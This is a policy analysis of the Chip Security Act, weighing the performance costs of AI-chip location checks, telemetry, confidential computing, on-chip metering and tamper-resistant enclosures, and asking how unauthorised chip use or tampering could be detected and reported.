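Critics of the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, argue that monitoring would slow AI chips down. In an essay for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, Luke O'Grady writes that chips would need additional components, draw more power and spend time on extra processing, and that "even slightly degraded performance can have a significant impact at scale". He says foreign customers might then turn to Chinese suppliers. The essay gives no figures for any of these effects.

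For an operator with 100,000 AI chips, a 1% performance loss is like losing 1,000 chips, while a loss of one part in a million is like losing a tenth of one chip. The losses from designs that Congress might require span this range and extend beyond it. Researchers have measured the loss from confidential computing in some detail, but the other designs have only estimates, and some have no estimates at all.

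### A signed ping

A location check needs a signature from the chip and a few short messages to and from a landmark server. Suppose that signing takes 5 ms, which is only an assumption, and that the chip does nothing else in the meantime. One signature an hour then takes up this share of the chip's time:

0.005 s / 3,600 s ≈ 1.4 parts per million

Across 100,000 chips, that is the work of about a seventh of one chip.

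A thorough check would need more signatures. If four landmarks each sent 20 pings every hour, the chip would sign 80 times an hour. Those signatures would take 0.4 seconds, equivalent to losing 11 chips out of 100,000, or about half a chip if the check ran once a day. The network traffic is negligible because 80 exchanges of 1 kilobyte each would occupy a 1-gigabit connection for less than a millisecond.

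The actual performance loss is probably lower, because a chip can sign on a small control processor while its main circuits keep calculating. Even if signing took 50 ms, an hourly signature would lose only as much computing as 1.4 chips in 100,000 provide.

O'Grady's point about components and power applies better to ways of locating a chip that don't rely on pings. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that locating a device by radio could require technology the chip would not otherwise need, and would increase its power consumption. A ping uses an existing device key and network connection. In the same article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called location verification a "low-lift intervention".

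### Continuous telemetry

Telemetry runs all the time, but the chips already have most of what it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, reports that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, notes in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that chips already transmit large amounts of temperature and power data.

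Neither source measures how much reading the counters slows the chip. The amount of data, at least, seems manageable. Twenty 8-byte readings per second come to 160 bytes per second per chip, or roughly 16 megabytes per second for 100,000 chips. The server's central processor can do most of the collecting. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already gathers similar data from many owners' GPUs, so those owners evidently find any loss of performance tolerable.

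More detailed monitoring slows a chip more. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) had to put the GPU into a debugging mode to time the individual commands sent to it by a central processor. That mode slowed the work, so they excluded those runs from their speed results. Requiring chips to report average utilisation every minute would probably slow them very little, but requiring a record of every operation could slow them considerably.

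### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a chip mode that isolates and encrypts work so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Regulators might require this mode if they wanted the chip to sign statements about its work that the operator could not falsify. Signing would take about as much computing as a ping. The main slowdown comes from the encryption, which applies to the customer's ordinary work for as long as the mode is on.

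In confidential mode, the central processor's memory is encrypted, so the GPU can't read it directly as it would in an ordinary server. Instead, the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area, and the receiver decrypts it. Inside the GPU, access controls protect the memory without encrypting it, so calculations run at almost full speed.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the difference on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but transfers from the central processor to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

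The slower transfer rate matters most when an operator loads a model. Once the model is running, delays on small transfers slow it more than the lower rate does. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each round of tokens, the central processor sends the GPU instructions and reads back the result. Normally these exchanges overlap with the next calculation. In confidential mode, the GPU sits idle during them because each copy has a fixed setup time, which Yin and Wang put at roughly 330 microseconds regardless of size, and copies that would normally run in parallel have to queue.

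Both Blackwell studies find that the delay arises in exchanges between the central processor and the GPU, but they disagree about which ones add the most. Yin and Wang traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in one test to 1,138 small copies. Asad and Grunseid point to the commands that start each piece of work. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a round of tokens needs around 185 of them, which adds more than 2 ms per round. The studies used different GPUs, models and loads, so both explanations could be right.

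### What the benchmarks found

Early results for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, were encouraging. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues ran three language models and found an average performance loss of less than 9%. The loss was close to zero for the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, on an H100. Larger models and longer texts require more GPU calculation for each exchange with the central processor, so the fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of the time.

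Later H100 tests found larger losses. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models, whose throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% lower in confidential mode than in normal mode. They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential figure. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode. They recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

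Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a much harder case, in which an H100 kept swapping models in and out of its memory. In confidential mode, each swap sends an entire model through the slow encrypted path. The H100 handled 45–70% more work in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced its output by 31–41%.

The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput. "Requests at once" is the number of user requests the system was handling at the same time, which is close to what engineers call batch size.

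| Study | GPUs | Test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | H100 and H200 | Three models, various text lengths | Under 9% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
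| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once, default settings | 21% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, modified software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 12% |

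Most of the variation in performance loss comes from the software and the type of work. Asad and Grunseid moved the reading of results to a separate thread, so the rest of the program no longer had to wait for it. They report that the loss fell from 39% to under 1%, but this overstates the improvement because it compares a small model with a much larger one. On a single GPU, however, they report that the change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which matched normal mode. On the B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput by changing one scheduling setting, which left a loss of about 9%.

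Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala. Both companies stand to gain if customers adopt confidential computing, but both studies report results that would discourage customers. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of differences of a few percentage points.

The performance loss may grow as GPUs get faster. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang found a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on the B300. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner but has to wait just as long for each transfer. A new hardware standard, TDISP, would let a GPU exchange data with protected memory directly. Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove much of this loss, but hardware and driver support was not yet available for the system they tested.

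Training is the more relevant case for O'Grady, who worries about slowing the development of frontier AI models. During training, GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and confidential mode encrypts this traffic too. In the eight-GPU test, each training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. Essentially all of the delay came from the exchange between GPUs, which Asad and Grunseid think is a hardware limit that better software cannot remove. With 8-bit arithmetic, which speeds up the calculations but not the exchanges, the loss was about 19%.

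A 12% loss across 100,000 chips would equal the loss of 12,000 chips. The actual loss could be higher, because the test used a single server and a frontier training run uses thousands. Confidential mode on this system blocks the direct route that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance.

Confidential mode can increase the energy a GPU needs for the same work, even though it does not make the GPU draw more power. In the test where throughput fell by 39%, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it was often idle. Throughput fell by more than power did, so each token took about 29% more energy. In a well-tuned test where throughput fell by about 2%, the energy per token hardly changed.

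These studies show how much performance customers would lose if they had to run all their work in confidential mode. None measured the slowdown from attestation itself. A regulator who wanted only a signed report of a chip's identity and firmware would have little reason to require confidential mode, and customers who already use it for privacy would lose no further performance. Requiring both confidential mode and detailed telemetry would also be a problem, because the mode disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools to stop them from leaking protected data.

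### New metering circuits

The H100's existing counters are a weak basis for enforcement. Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and that firmware can access them, so a dishonest owner might be able to falsify the readings. A tamper-resistant meter would probably need new circuits.

The usual estimate, from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), is that such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Petrie proposes spreading 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance of operations, count it down as the chip worked, and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out, unless a new signed licence had arrived.

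Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, rounded up, each block needs 40,000 transistors, and all 10,000 blocks need 400 million. That is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

Petrie treats this share of transistors as a share of chip area. But 0.5% of the transistors could occupy more than 0.5% of the chip, because designers pack transistors more tightly in memory arrays than in ordinary logic. The estimate also leaves out the circuits that would carry licences to the blocks. However, a block that only counted operations could be smaller than one that also checks licences and stops the chip.

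The effect on speed depends on how the designer makes room for the blocks. Keeping the chip the same size and removing some computing circuits might reduce performance by around 0.5%, equivalent to losing 500 chips out of 100,000. A slightly larger chip would be as fast as before but cost more to make. Petrie would place the blocks where signals have time to spare, so they don't delay calculations. This approach is sensible, but nobody has built the design to test whether it works.

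Ansari describes another design in which a separate guard processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure, checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Its effect on speed is unknown. The confidential computing tests give some idea of the possible slowdown, since encrypting the traffic between GPUs cut its speed by 11–18%. A guard processor that could not keep up with the traffic could therefore reduce performance far more than circuits that take up 0.5% of the chip.

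### Anti-tamper enclosures

An ordinary seal on a server uses no computing time. A strong enclosure might, but engineers have not yet produced one that could be tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists the design and manufacture of suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems. There is no good figure for the performance loss, although it is fairly clear what would cause it.

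Heat is the most obvious difficulty with an enclosure. In Asad and Grunseid's training test, a B200 drew about 960 watts in normal mode, so eight in one server would give off nearly 7.7 kilowatts. The enclosure has to let cooling air or liquid through while keeping tools and probes out. If it restricts the flow, the fans or pumps must work harder, or the chips will run hotter and slow down. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings than air, but the designer still has to protect each one.

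Repairs would also take longer. A technician who opens the enclosure to replace a failed part would break the seal or cause the device to erase its keys, and a trusted person would then have to check and restore the server. If this kept each server out of use for one extra day a year, the operator would lose 0.27% of its capacity, equivalent to about 274 chips in 100,000. Thick walls or shielding could also reduce the number of servers that fit in a rack, so operators would need more floor space and longer cables between machines, even if each chip ran at full speed.

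### Engineering, delays and downtime

Some costs would not show up in a speed test. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate prepared for Congress by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the bill's cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for the equivalent of ten more staff at BIS. CBO also expects the bill's requirements for private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only requests for information from companies that do not need an export licence. US law does not count new licence conditions as mandates on business, so CBO did not estimate what chip makers would spend on engineering.

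Secure manufacturing can be expensive even when the added part is simple. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering about a 2020 study of adding location tracking to a $2 microcontroller, with the final programming and testing done in secure rooms at a subcontractor. The price would have risen to $5 because Infineon would have had to pay higher rates, order minimum quantities and keep the rooms fully occupied. It decided to rely on cryptographic keys in its chips instead. An extra $3 would be trivial for an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but the requirements that caused the increase could matter for chips at any price.

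New circuits would also take time to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. A company could do much of this work alongside its normal development, but if it had to hold back a finished chip, the lost computing work could quickly exceed the loss from any small slowdown. For a buyer who keeps chips for four years, a one-month delay loses about as much work as a 2% slowdown over the whole period, unless older chips can fill the gap.

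Downtime would be the largest risk if a failed check could stop a chip. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so every restart requires new licences. Petrie suggests making licences last for days to give operators time to deal with network failures. Still, a chip that shut down for one day a year would lose about 2,000 times as much computing as it would by producing one signature an hour all year. The loss could be greater in training, where thousands of chips work in step and one stopped chip can hold up the rest.

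### Which version of the law would bring which cost?

If companies met the first stage of the May 2025 bill with signed pings, they would lose a few parts per million of computing performance, or perhaps a hundred or so with very frequent checks. O'Grady's objection is much stronger against the second stage. Compulsory workload verification could involve continuous telemetry, confidential computing or new metering circuits, and a function for disabling illicitly acquired chips would risk downtime.

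Under the U.S. House of Representatives amendment of June 2026, the initial rule would take no computing time if the Secretary of Commerce required only audits. Pings would take as much computing time as under the May bill. The mechanisms recommended at this stage must also be cost-effective and ensure "the technology leadership of the United States". A requirement that slowed training by 12% would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

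The amendment's later enhancements could be more burdensome, since they could include anti-tamper enclosures or new security circuits. Metering is less likely than under the May bill, though the Secretary could still consider it. The amendment does not mention confidential computing, but it requires the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing enhancements. If those enhancements involved looking at customers' work, that requirement could be used to argue for making confidential mode mandatory.

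## Can unauthorised use be detected without exposing the customer's work?

Cloud companies rent out AI chips over the internet, so a chip can pass every location check while a customer barred by export rules is using it. At Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The two routes that worry lawmakers are remote access and purchases through Southeast Asian intermediaries, according to Mollman (2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

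The chip doesn't record who is using it. The server's central processor sends it calculations, which look the same whoever is paying for them. The customer's name is in the cloud company's accounts, though it may not have been checked.

### What counts as unauthorised?

The June amendment would have the Secretary of Commerce study ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, but the U.S. House of Representatives text does not define the phrase. It could mean at least three things:

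- *The wrong user.* A barred company rents an approved chip. This leaves no trace in the hardware.
- *The wrong purpose.* An approved customer does military work on chips licensed for commercial use. The hardware can show what kind of calculation is running, but not what the result is for.
- *Too much computing.* A customer exceeds an agreed limit. Every operation takes time and energy, so this leaves the most direct trace, but someone has to add up the work of all the chips the customer uses.

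Most research addresses the narrower question of whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one to answer users (inference). Researchers chose this question mainly because proposed AI treaties and regulations would limit large training runs. It fits export rules poorly, because an approved customer may train models and a barred customer breaks the rules even by running a chatbot. Detecting training mainly helps an export official check what a customer has said it is doing.

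### Power and utilisation

In inference, a model makes a forward pass, which calculates an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then changes the parameters. These phases leave patterns in a chip's power draw and memory use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made once-a-second recordings of nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including utilisation, memory use, power draw and temperature. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into types. It separated training from inference, scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the recordings that contained no training.

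If 100,000 chips ran only inference, that error rate would make about 3,000 of them look as if they were training at any given moment. An inspector could remove random errors by waiting for repeated flags. But if the classifier mistakes a particular inference program for training, it will probably keep making the same mistake.

These readings also pass through software that the machine's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way around this, using a current probe clamped around the power cable of an H200. The researchers recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power caused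 by the update.

Every training recording in their test lasted five seconds and contained at least one complete update. Training steps can take much longer for large models. In Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU training test, a step took about 14 seconds, so roughly two-thirds of five-second recordings would have missed the update. A monitor in real use would need to record for longer.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training. It learned only what the operator's declared work looked like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds.

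| Study | Recordings | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours, one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% detected |

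The two classifiers had the most trouble detecting training when small amounts of it were mixed into a lot of inference. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures come from evaders who could study an earlier version of the classifier. But disguising training slowed it by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so an evader would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

Kimpson's method looks the most accurate, but it depends on a record that contains all the declared work and nothing else. When the record left out idling, the detector was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When it left out prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, the detector flagged all prefill. A cloud company whose customers run new programs every day would face this problem constantly. A dishonest operator could also run some training while the inspector was making the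 record. In one test, adding 18 recordings of training to 340 of permitted work completely hid one kind of disguised training.

Even with a good record, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. That rate is unreliable because it comes from a single alarm, but human inspectors could follow up every alarm only if the true rate were thousands of times lower. Honest work also changes. Inference requests often arrive in bursts that swing a GPU between idle and near-peak power, according to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), so a service's pattern may shift with its users' habits.

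In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult if a state were trying to hide that work. The newer results are more encouraging, but they don't overturn that judgement, because the researchers devised the disguises themselves and both probe studies used a single GPU. Kimpson's AI workloads also used a model with only 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

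### Memory and traffic between chips

Large training runs should be harder to hide than training on a single GPU because their GPUs constantly exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training, which they attribute partly to these communication patterns. But none of its nine readings measures the direct links between GPUs, so it must have relied on indirect effects. Measuring the links directly might work better, but scientific simulations can also exchange a lot of data, so an inspector could mistake one for training.

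Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would intercept the traffic and check it against the declared work. Taps could reveal much more than a traffic counter, including the customer's data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of reading it, which is less intrusive. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections within the group but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the large volumes of data that training needs.

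This would restrict honest customers as well, and the June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality. The restriction may also become less effective, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to Ansari.

An inspector who trusts neither the chip nor the server could instead use timed puzzles. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) sent GPUs calculations that need a known amount of processing or memory. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer to finish them. The delay can show how busy a chip is, but not what it is doing or for whom, and a chip that has slowed down only because it is hot could look busy. The puzzles also use computing time and power.

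### Can a power meter count operations?

Every operation on a chip uses energy, but the amount varies so widely that a limit on total computing is hard to check with an electricity meter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Most of the difference came from the number format, since an 8-bit operation uses much less energy than a 32-bit one.

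An operator can hide work in the gap between what the declared work might have used and what it really used:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the operator chooses the values that use the least energy for the declared work and the inspector has to allow for those that use the most, the difference is enough to run about two hidden operations for each declared one.

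The chip also needs time to do the hidden work. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of its capacity. The A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the remaining 58% it could do 1.16 times as many operations as a full period of declared work would contain. A real operator might not be able to reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% only under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work under matching conditions. A power meter alone therefore cannot enforce a computing limit, even if it can often distinguish training from inference.

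### Signed records of the code

Attestation can cover a customer's program as well as the chip's firmware. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can fingerprint a program and sign the fingerprint. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records to show how developers had trained a model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

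A signed fingerprint is stronger evidence than a power pattern because it is harder for the operator to fake. But it identifies only the program, and the same training software can build a translation model or a military one. An honest customer who installs an update will also produce a fingerprint that the inspector does not recognise.

To learn more, the inspector needs more access. In proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used after each one. The inspector then reruns selected stretches of training to check whether they produce the next saved copy. This could show how the developer made a particular model, but the inspector's computers need the model and the data, which the developer wants to protect.

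### Counting inside the chip

On-chip metering would count operations directly, avoiding the uncertainty about energy. An owner could falsify the counters in current GPUs, so a protected meter would need new circuits. The usual estimate is that these would take up less than 1% of the chip.

A meter on one chip also knows nothing about the rest of a training run. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed system that would combine counts from many chips without disclosing them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a guard processor, which they call a guarantee processor. A check on the size of a training run could work like this:

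1. The guarantee processor reads the instructions and data passing between the AI chip and the outside world.
2. It calculates how many operations the chip has contributed to the run.
3. It exchanges signed totals with the guarantee processors on other chips, taking care not to count the same work twice.
4. It compares the combined total with the agreed limit.
5. It signs a statement that the run stayed below the limit, without giving the exact figure.

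The same processor could also enforce rules by blocking the chip. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional, and a rule that required only monitoring could leave it out.

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and suggest that a typical customer might accept a cost increase of 1–2%. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development. A retrofit would be faster, for example by replacing the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the wider network, with a version that also checks the traffic. Firmware or ordinary software would be faster still, but would depend on the security of existing chips.

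### Does a prototype exist?

Ansari's April 2026 survey reports that Barnett and colleagues judged on-chip mechanisms to be at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes. Ansari rates metering and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes.

Parts of such a system exist. Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype for measuring power in April 2025, and in 2026 the two probe studies showed that an external sensor can identify training. Rahman and Tajdari have released their code. None of these is a complete guarantee processor, because they collect and sort measurements but do not check traffic between chips or produce a signed verdict from inside a sealed device.

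In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's counters still did not exist. The low rating therefore still seems right for protected metering and FlexHEG. It never applied to workload classification, which Ansari rates as deployable now if the operator cooperates and as a near-term prospect if the operator tries to evade it.

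### What an honest customer would reveal

The nine readings contain no model parameters, training data or program code, so Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method protects privacy. But the readings can still be commercially sensitive. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so memory readings from all the chips running it give a rough ceiling on its size. The number of chips and the length of a training run indicate how much computing went into a model, and the end of the run suggests when it might be released. During inference, utilisation rises and falls with demand, which would be useful for a competitor to know.

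Nvidia already receives much of this information from customers who use Fleet Intelligence. Huang (2026) told the Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. Similar data could help classify customers' work if Nvidia collected it often enough, though nothing in its published documentation suggests that it does.

Faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and parameters of models from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from data on which parts of a model were active. A probe that takes millions of readings a second is therefore a greater risk to confidentiality than a counter that a program reads once a second, even if the inspector uses both only to look for training.

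The inspector doesn't need to keep all those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate from 10 million to about 39,000 readings a second, with little effect on accuracy. Kimpson turned each five-second window, about a million readings, into 25 numbers. A device beside the chip could compute these numbers, delete the recording and send only an alarm. Regulators could also exempt small customers. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

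FlexHEG would release even less, since an outsider would see only a yes-or-no verdict. But if a regulator could keep changing the limit and asking again, ten verdicts would narrow a total to about a thousandth of its original range. Restricting who can change the limit is therefore as important as restricting what each verdict reveals. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rule changes could need approval from several parties, and that outsiders should be able to inspect the whole design. The guarantee processor would still have access to the customer's traffic, so the customer would have to trust that nobody could break into the processor.

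### Identifying the customer instead

None of these methods identifies a barred user. That requires checking who the customer is. Banks already do this under "know your customer" rules, and governments could require cloud companies to do the same. Ansari describes a version in which the company would verify a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose.

The company already records how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing, so it would not need to look at the customer's code or data. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a limit. The licence requirement for remote access in the December 2026 defence bill would make identity checks more important, because a company must know who its customer is to tell whether it needs a licence.

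A 2023 executive order set a US precedent for checking foreign cloud customers, but the White House revoked it in January 2025. A barred company can get around such checks by renting through a front company, splitting its work among several providers or choosing a provider in a country with weaker rules. A provider's records are also of little use if the provider is helping to evade the controls.

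Workload classification could close some of these gaps. A customer that rents chips controls its own programs but usually not the server, so it cannot forge the readings as easily as the server's operator can. If a customer said it was running a chatbot but its chips appeared to be training a model for weeks, the cloud provider could ask for an explanation and report only the cases it could not resolve. The detailed readings would stay with a company that already has access to them. This arrangement needs no new hardware, but a dishonest provider could falsify both the customer's name and the chips' readings. Exposing that would take an inspector, a whistleblower or a sensor that the provider did not control.

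## Can a chip detect tampering and report it?

Nearly every technical check on an AI chip relies on equipment in the owner's building, where the owner can open the server, rewrite its software and pull out its network cable. Engineers know how to build devices that detect some of this interference. Reporting it to a regulator is harder, because the chip needs the owner's electricity and internet connection to send the report.

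An owner can interfere at four points, and a detector that protects one of them usually misses attacks on the others.

| What the owner tampers with | What could reveal it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting software | Missing replies, or readings that contradict each other | Invented readings that look plausible |
| Firmware | Secure boot and attestation | An attack that exploits a flaw in genuine firmware |
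| Chip package or server | Seals, meshes and sensors | An attack on a part outside the protected area |
| Device key | A physical fingerprint of the chip, or two machines answering as one chip | Careful use of a single copied key |

### Software and firmware

The reporting software is the easiest target. If a customer removes the Fleet Intelligence agent, for example, replies stop arriving. If the customer alters it to send false readings, a verifier has to look for contradictions, such as a chip that reports light use in a server whose electricity meter shows full power. A careful forger would avoid these, so a verifier should give little weight to any reading the chip has not signed. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act did not specify what enforcement would follow if users falsified telemetry.

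A signed reading can be trusted only if the firmware that produced it can be trusted. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature at start-up and rejects altered versions, and attestation lets a verifier confirm which version is running. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that attestation on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs covers the firmware and its configuration. Taking the lid off the server would therefore not change the result.

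Attestation can also miss an attack on genuine firmware, because someone who exploits a flaw after the chip has started may control it while its fingerprint still looks correct. The designer can usually fix the flaw with an update, and the verifier can then reject older versions. But the first code a chip runs is often in read-only memory, so a flaw there lasts as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues list Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia among the companies whose secure boot has failed. As evidence of improvement, they note that publicly known methods of breaking an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

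### Payment terminals and bank security modules

Banks have long kept secret keys in places they do not fully control. A payment terminal on a shop counter holds keys that protect customers' PINs, and a thief or a dishonest shopkeeper might want them. In its own data centres, a bank uses hardware security modules, which are sealed boxes or cards that store keys and do calculations with them. The best-protected devices combine several kinds of detector:

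- *A conductive mesh* of fine wires surrounds the electronics. A drill or probe that cuts a wire, or connects two of them, changes the mesh's electrical resistance.
- *Light sensors* react when someone opens a package that should be dark inside.
- *Voltage and temperature sensors* detect attempts to push the circuit outside its normal range, which can make it skip a security check.
- *A small battery* keeps the detectors working while the device is unplugged.

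When a detector trips, the device erases its keys. The US government's standard for such equipment, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of protection. Their physical requirements, in simplified form, are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components, with no special protection against tampering |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door |
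| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, with active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Under the FIPS 140 standard, Level 2 devices are tamper-evident, and Level 3 and 4 devices are tamper-responsive. A regulator worried about a skilled owner with plenty of time would want something close to Level 4. But even a Level 4 device doesn't have to alert anyone. A bank learns of tampering because its module stops working, and it investigates because it is the victim. The holder of a diverted AI chip would be the suspect and so has little reason to report the tampering.

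A payment terminal is a closer comparison, since its holder may also be dishonest. But a terminal without keys cannot take card payments, so the shopkeeper has to ask for a replacement. An AI chip can keep training models without its device key, so losing the key would hurt the chip's owner only if customers insisted on attestation or the chip were designed not to work without the key. The second design would be a kill switch, which the June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require.

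Ansari describes a guarantee processor that would permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if it detected an intrusion. According to the proposal, a high standard of physical security "could take several years" to achieve.

### Why a GPU server is harder to seal

A bank's security module is small, gives off modest heat and can stay permanently sealed in solid resin. A GPU server is much larger, and its tamper-detecting mesh has to leave gaps for cooling, power and dozens of network connections.

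Technicians also have to open the servers. One million AI chips fill 125,000 servers of eight chips each. If every server needed opening once every two years, there would be about 170 legitimate openings a day. Someone other than the owner's technicians would have to restore the seals, because otherwise the owner could reseal a server after tampering with it.

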